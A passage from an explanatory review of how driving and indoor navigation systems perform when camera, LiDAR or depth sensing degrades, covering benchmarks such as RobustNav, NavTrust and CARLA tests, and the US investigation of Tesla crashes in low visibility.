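*ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using camera, LiDAR and radar recordings from real fog, rain and snow. Many models chose cautious actions but often could not identify where the danger was or which path was safe. Slowing down is usually good advice in fog, so a model can give it without finding the obstacle.

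A better test would reward a model for recognising when the images don't show enough to answer the question. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) notes that many reference answers in existing driving question sets can't be inferred from the images alone. Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, address this by asking each question twice, first with enough visual evidence to answer it and then without a necessary camera view or earlier frame. In the second case, the correct response is to decline to answer.

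The best untrained model answered 67.3% of the questions correctly when it had enough evidence. But a model answered correctly, declined when it should, and marked all the relevant objects in only 21.6% of the pairs. Training on about 13,000 similar pairs raised this share to 63.3% for Gemma-4-12B, so models can learn to decline to answer. However, the training and test questions follow the same design and the images are undamaged, so the results don't show whether the model would also decline in heavy fog.

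## When robots act on degraded perception

A detection score cannot be converted into a crash rate. Missing a car parked behind the robot lowers the score as much as missing one directly in front of it. Benchmarks also score each frame separately. A detector that misses a pedestrian in every tenth frame can score the same as one that misses her for two seconds straight, but a robot using the second detector is much more likely to hit her.

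Some errors also grow as the robot moves. Suppose one model points a car alternately 1° too far left and 1° too far right, while another always points it 1° too far left. Both have the same average absolute error. The first car wobbles, while the second, at 20 km/h, drifts about 10 centimetres a second and is a metre off course after ten seconds. Its camera then shows the street from a position that was rare in training, so the next error may be larger. But a good controller may equally well detect the drift and correct it before it matters.

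Only a closed-loop test can show such effects, because the model's output moves the robot and so changes what it senses next. In an open-loop test, the model plans a path from recorded data, but the robot never follows it.

### What open-loop tests can show

Open-loop tests can at least show which errors change the plan. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, chose 691 moments from nuScenes when a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist was close to the path the human driver then took. They added simulated glare or lens dirt to the image, once over the road user and once at the same height on the far side of the image. They then ran three models that turn camera images and text into a planned path.

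Damage to the image changed the plans only when it covered the road user. Two of the models, AutoVLA and Impromptu-VLA, kept their speed or sped up when the damage hid the hazard, and AutoVLA's plans collided more often. Qwen-Drive-1.0 slowed down instead, but collided more often in fog, which lowers the contrast of the whole image. A benchmark that damages the entire image, as RoboBEV does, mixes the effect of lower image quality with the effect of hiding the one object that matters.

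Open-loop collision rates are hard to interpret as risks. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) replaced the nuScenes images given to the planner BridgeAD with blank ones, and the collision rate rose from 0.09% to only 1.83%. A car driving blind would soon hit something, but these plans cover just a few seconds and the other road users follow their recorded paths.

The same paper compares planners in open and closed loop with working sensors. UniAD has an average open-loop path error of 0.73 metres and succeeds on 16% of the closed-loop routes. TCP-traj, which learned partly from an expert driver's internal features, has an error of 1.70 metres but succeeds on 30% of the routes.

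Under corruption too, a method with higher path error can have a lower collision rate. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a method applied at test time slightly increased path error but gave the lowest collision rate in every kind of bad weather. OpenEMMA's relative collision score below 100% is weak evidence of robustness, because the model already collided so often on clean data that corruption could add few more collisions.

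### RobustNav: indoor robots with damaged cameras and motors

Researchers have tested indoor robots in closed loop for longer, because simulated flats take few resources to run. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested a simulated robot on two tasks in 15 flats it had not seen in training. In the point-goal task, the robot has to reach given coordinates using a position sensor and compass. In the object-goal task, it has to find an object, such as a television, without either instrument. At each step the robot moves 25 centimetres, turns 30° or declares that it has arrived, and it has at most 300 steps.

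The table gives success rates in percent for selected faults. Visual faults with adjustable severity are shown at their highest setting. The second column shows how often ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier, correctly named the object in a photograph with the same damage.

| Fault | Classifier accuracy | Point goal, camera | Point goal, camera and depth | Object goal, camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
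| None | 69.8 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 31.1 |
| Low light | 35.8 | 94.4 | 99.5 | 10.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.1 | 95.7 | 99.4 | 10.6 |
| Cracked lens | 57.7 | 82.1 | 95.7 | 7.2 |
| Defocus blur | 9.4 | 75.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 |
| Speckle noise | 7.8 | 67.4 | 98.7 | 9.0 |
| Narrower view | 45.4 | 42.5 | 89.1 | 9.8 |
| Spatter on the lens | 19.7 | 33.6 | 98.9 | 6.8 |
| Drift to one side | – | 95.7 | 93.4 | 29.7 |
| One turning direction fails | – | 20.6 | 20.6 | 4.2 |

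Across the seven visual faults, classifier accuracy has almost no relation to a robot's point-goal success with a camera (rank correlation 0.04). Object detection accuracy is no better a guide. A detector's mAP on simulated indoor images fell from 62.9 to 8.0 with spatter and to 6.6 in low light, yet the robot reached its goal 34% of the time with spatter and 94% of the time in low light. A robot that already knows where its goal is only has to avoid the furniture, not identify it, and dim images may still show the walls and gaps well enough for that.

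The object-goal robot does need to recognise objects, and low light cuts its success by about two thirds. So the same fault can be mild or severe, depending on the task.

Small motion errors did little harm, but in the point-goal task a motor fault that disabled left or right turns was worse than any visual fault. The robot could still have reached any heading by turning the other way, since eleven 30° turns to the right equal one to the left, but it had never needed to learn this. Adding a depth sensor didn't help, because the robot could already see well enough but chose the wrong actions.

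Faults also generally made the robots collide with things more often. In the object-goal task, the robots often declared success too early or failed to stop at the object. A perfect stopping rule would have raised success by 13.9 points under combined defocus blur and drift, versus 7.1 points without faults.

Remedies raised success under some faults but lowered it under others. Ordinary data augmentation raised success with the narrower view from 42.5% to 71.7%, but lowered it with spatter from 33.6% to 23.9%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also let robots adapt in the damaged environment for about 166,000 steps without telling them whether they had succeeded. One version, which learned to recognise how far an image had been rotated, raised success with spatter to 61.1% but lowered it with the cracked lens from 82.1% to 60.4%. With feedback on the task, the same number of steps brought success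 to 91.8% with spatter and 96.5% with the cracked lens.

### NavTrust: when the depth sensor fails

In *RobustNav*, the depth sensor always worked perfectly. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) corrupted both the colour images and the depth measurements of seven newer navigation systems, some of which follow written directions while the others search for an object. The depth faults included random noise, missing readings from glass or shiny surfaces, and false distances caused by light bouncing off several surfaces.

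| System | Success, clean | With depth noise | With bounced light |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETPNav (follows directions) | 56% | 53% | 53% |
| WMNav (finds objects) | 55% | 49% | 47% |
| L3MVN (finds objects) | 50% | 2% | 34% |
| VLFM (finds objects) | 50% | 0% | 27% |

VLFM was the most robust of the seven to image damage, keeping 94% of its clean success rate on average, but it failed completely with noisy depth. It relies on depth to map its surroundings, so its tolerance of bad images is no evidence that it can handle bad depth data. BEVFusion relies similarly on LiDAR.

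Jiang and colleagues attribute WMNav's resilience to its design, since it makes decisions from colour images and uses depth only for geometry. This can't be the whole explanation, because ETPNav chooses its next waypoints from depth alone, yet noise lowers its success rate by only three points. Missing readings lower it much more, to 37%.

The team also tested remedies on ETPNav. Training with one fault throughout each run kept 92% of the clean success rate under image damage and 72% under depth damage. Changing the fault at every frame did slightly worse, at 89% and 67%, perhaps because ETPNav builds a map over time and depends on consistent input. The winning detector in the RoboDrive Challenge also performed better when image alterations stayed consistent over time.

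A student network that learned from a robust teacher kept 93% and 85%. Adding small correction layers for depth raised the share kept under depth damage from 62% to 89%, but with similar layers for colour images, the share kept under image damage was only 33%. All these versions were trained on the kind of damage used in the test.

Results from a short test on a real robot were consistent with the simulation. Without faults, ETPNav and the camera-only Uni-NaVid both reached the goal in 25 steps. Uni-NaVid failed both when the images were dark and noisy and when they dropped out, while ETPNav reached the goal in 50 and 52 steps respectively. Training ETPNav on damaged data reduced these to 42 and 46. The test took place in a single laboratory, so it isn't enough to estimate how often either model would fail elsewhere, and *NavTrust* leaves out motion faults such as slipping wheels.

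The social navigation track of the 2025 RoboSense Challenge also used simulated homes, but with people walking through them. Robots with colour and depth cameras had to reach a goal without disturbing anyone. Kong and colleagues emphasise varied layouts, blocked views and human movement, so the track tests occlusion and crowds more than sensor faults.

Robot-arm models also lose the most performance when the camera or the robot's body changes. In simulated tabletop tasks, *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) measured average success rates of 58% and 60% under these changes, compared with 95% under new lighting. The six models' ranking on clean tasks did not predict their ranking under such changes, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) found similar reversals among 17 models.

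### Driving in simulation with damaged sensors

Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, tested complete driving systems in the CARLA simulator. The cars drove 36 routes, averaging 1.5 kilometres, with faults affecting the camera, the LiDAR or both. These included dirt on the lens, flare, darkness, blur, lost laser returns and a blocked wedge of the LiDAR's view. Each fault lasted for the whole route.

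CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by an infraction score, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision, red-light violation or other offence.

| System | Driving score, camera damaged | LiDAR damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for both sensors | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

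VG-SAF, from Tao and colleagues, estimates how reliable each part of the camera and LiDAR data is, then gives less weight to unreliable regions and shifts weight between the sensors. When data from both sensors was degraded, it completed 87% of the route on average, but infractions cut its score by about half. Tao and colleagues give no separate collision counts, though they report that faults affecting all the data, such as darkness, tended to make TransFuser drive off the road, while local blockages tended to cause collisions.

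The scores vary by 5 to 7 points across three runs, so chance could explain part of VG-SAF's 8.5-point lead with a damaged LiDAR. VG-SAF was also trained on the same kinds of fault, although on other routes. There are no scores with undamaged sensors, so the table ranks the systems under faults but doesn't show how much the faults lowered each one's score.

TransFuser did slightly better with a damaged LiDAR than with a damaged camera, the reverse of BEVFusion's result in detection tests. The difference is small and the faults are not equally severe, but one plausible reason is that driving requires obeying traffic lights, which LiDAR can't read and nuScenes detection scores don't cover. Tao and colleagues' LiDAR-only system often ran red lights even where the LiDAR data were good enough to follow the road.

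A higher driving score doesn't always mean safer driving. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) blocked a road in CARLA with two parked cars. A system that hit the cars and pushed through averaged 52.2, while the systems that stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6. If a collision multiplies the score by 0.6, a car that hits an obstacle and finishes the route scores 60, while one that stops safely at 40% of the route scores 40. In a test with damaged sensors, this rule could favour a system that fails to see an obstacle over one that sees it and stops.

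Bulat and colleagues propose instead counting correct decisions, which means passing when there is room and stopping otherwise. This measure still has to cover several kinds of situation, because systems that reliably stopped at the blocked road rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic.

### A real car with simulated faults

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran closed-loop tests on a real street without lane markings. They altered the live sensor data of a Volkswagen Passat as it drove past parked cars at 20 km/h. They first used recorded data to measure the effect of each fault, then drove with the faults their computers could simulate fast enough.

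The team tested two systems. One is a small network that steers directly from the camera image. The other groups nearby LiDAR points into objects and plans a path around them using a map. The table shows some of the mismatches between results on recorded data and results on the road. The effect on recorded data is the mean squared change in steering for the camera system, and the share of the original detections that were kept for the LiDAR system.

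| Fault | Effect on recorded data | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Camera: equalised brightness | 0.65 | Completed the route at the highest severity |
| Camera: pixelation | 0.10 | Oversteered after 72% of the route |
| Camera: high-pass filter | 0.10 | Collided after 96% of the route |
| LiDAR: points thinned at random | 74% kept | Completed the route at the highest severity |
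| LiDAR: beams removed | 75% kept | Collided at two of three severities |
| LiDAR: points thinned, another method | 97% kept | Collided at two of three severities |
| LiDAR: impulse noise | 96% kept | Failed at all three severities |

A company that used the recorded data to choose which faults to fix would have worked on raindrops and overlooked impulse noise. However, the camera faults that caused the largest steering errors in the recorded data, such as snowflakes, also caused failures on the road.

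The timing of missed detections may explain some of the LiDAR failures. In the runs without failure, the system still detected at least 94% of the vehicles within 5 metres, but Lambertenghi and colleagues saw cars vanish briefly and reappear. The LiDAR data arrived about five times a second. The planner can probably cope if a parked car disappears for one sweep in every 17, but if the car disappears for three in a row, the Passat travels more than three metres before the system detects it again.

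These results come from one street and two simple systems. The LiDAR system groups points by distance instead of using a trained detector, so it may react to stray points differently from the networks in *Robo3D*. The study included only 119 drives across all faults and severities, so some of the mismatches may be due to chance.

Some detailed weather simulations were also too slow to use in the car. Two snow models took 22 and 36 seconds per point cloud, against a limit of 0.2 seconds, so the team used simpler versions. Training on simulated faults still made the camera system more robust to real rain, glare and sensor artefacts without harming its normal driving. The team tested this on the street that supplied the training data, so the result doesn't show whether the benefit extends to other roads.

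### Can a robot tell that its sensing has degraded?

If a car can detect that its sensors are unreliable, it can slow down, stop or prompt its driver to take over. VG-SAF measures how unreliable each sensor is. For 12 of 13 faults, this measure rose to at least 3.2 times its normal level, and it reached 58 times when the LiDAR signal was lost. It rose by only 8% when the camera's colours shifted, though that fault was also mild. These figures are averages, so they don't show how often a warning based on the measure would be late or false.

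Guo and Song compare each image with the last one known to be clean to find regions that have become overexposed or lost their texture. Their method fills small damaged regions from the older image, and replaces the whole image if more than a quarter of it seems damaged. For each of the three models, this reduced collisions in the planned paths under the conditions that had harmed it, and did not significantly increase collisions on clean images.

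But the old image can be two seconds out of date. A car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time, and a pedestrian who has just stepped out won't appear in the old image. A car that starts out in fog has no clean image to compare with. Detecting the damage may therefore be more useful for deciding when to slow down than for repairing the image.

Confidence scores are a poor substitute. The language model that Mammen and colleagues tested in glare remained highly confident as its accuracy fell.

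### The US investigation of crashes in reduced visibility

Failure to recognise poor visibility is also a concern on public roads. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires human supervision. The agency had identified four crashes in which cars using the system entered areas where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused a reported injury.

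The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles. The agency planned to examine whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, whether similar crashes had occurred, and whether Tesla had changed the system in ways that affected how it performed when visibility was poor. Opening an evaluation does not mean the agency has found that the system is defective or that it caused the crashes.

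Crash reports record the outcome for a whole system, including the driver who is supposed to step in. The benchmarks count a missed pedestrian as an error without testing whether a driver, with a second or two to notice that the car hasn't braked, would step in.

Four crashes alone aren't enough to calculate a crash rate, which also requires the distance driven with the system in similar visibility. A comparison with human drivers would need the same figure for them. A crash in glare also wasn't necessarily caused by the glare. The cameras may have missed the pedestrian, the planner may have reacted badly to a correct detection, or the driver may have had time to brake but didn't. Telling these causes apart requires the car's recorded sensor data and, ideally, a repeat of the scene without the glare.
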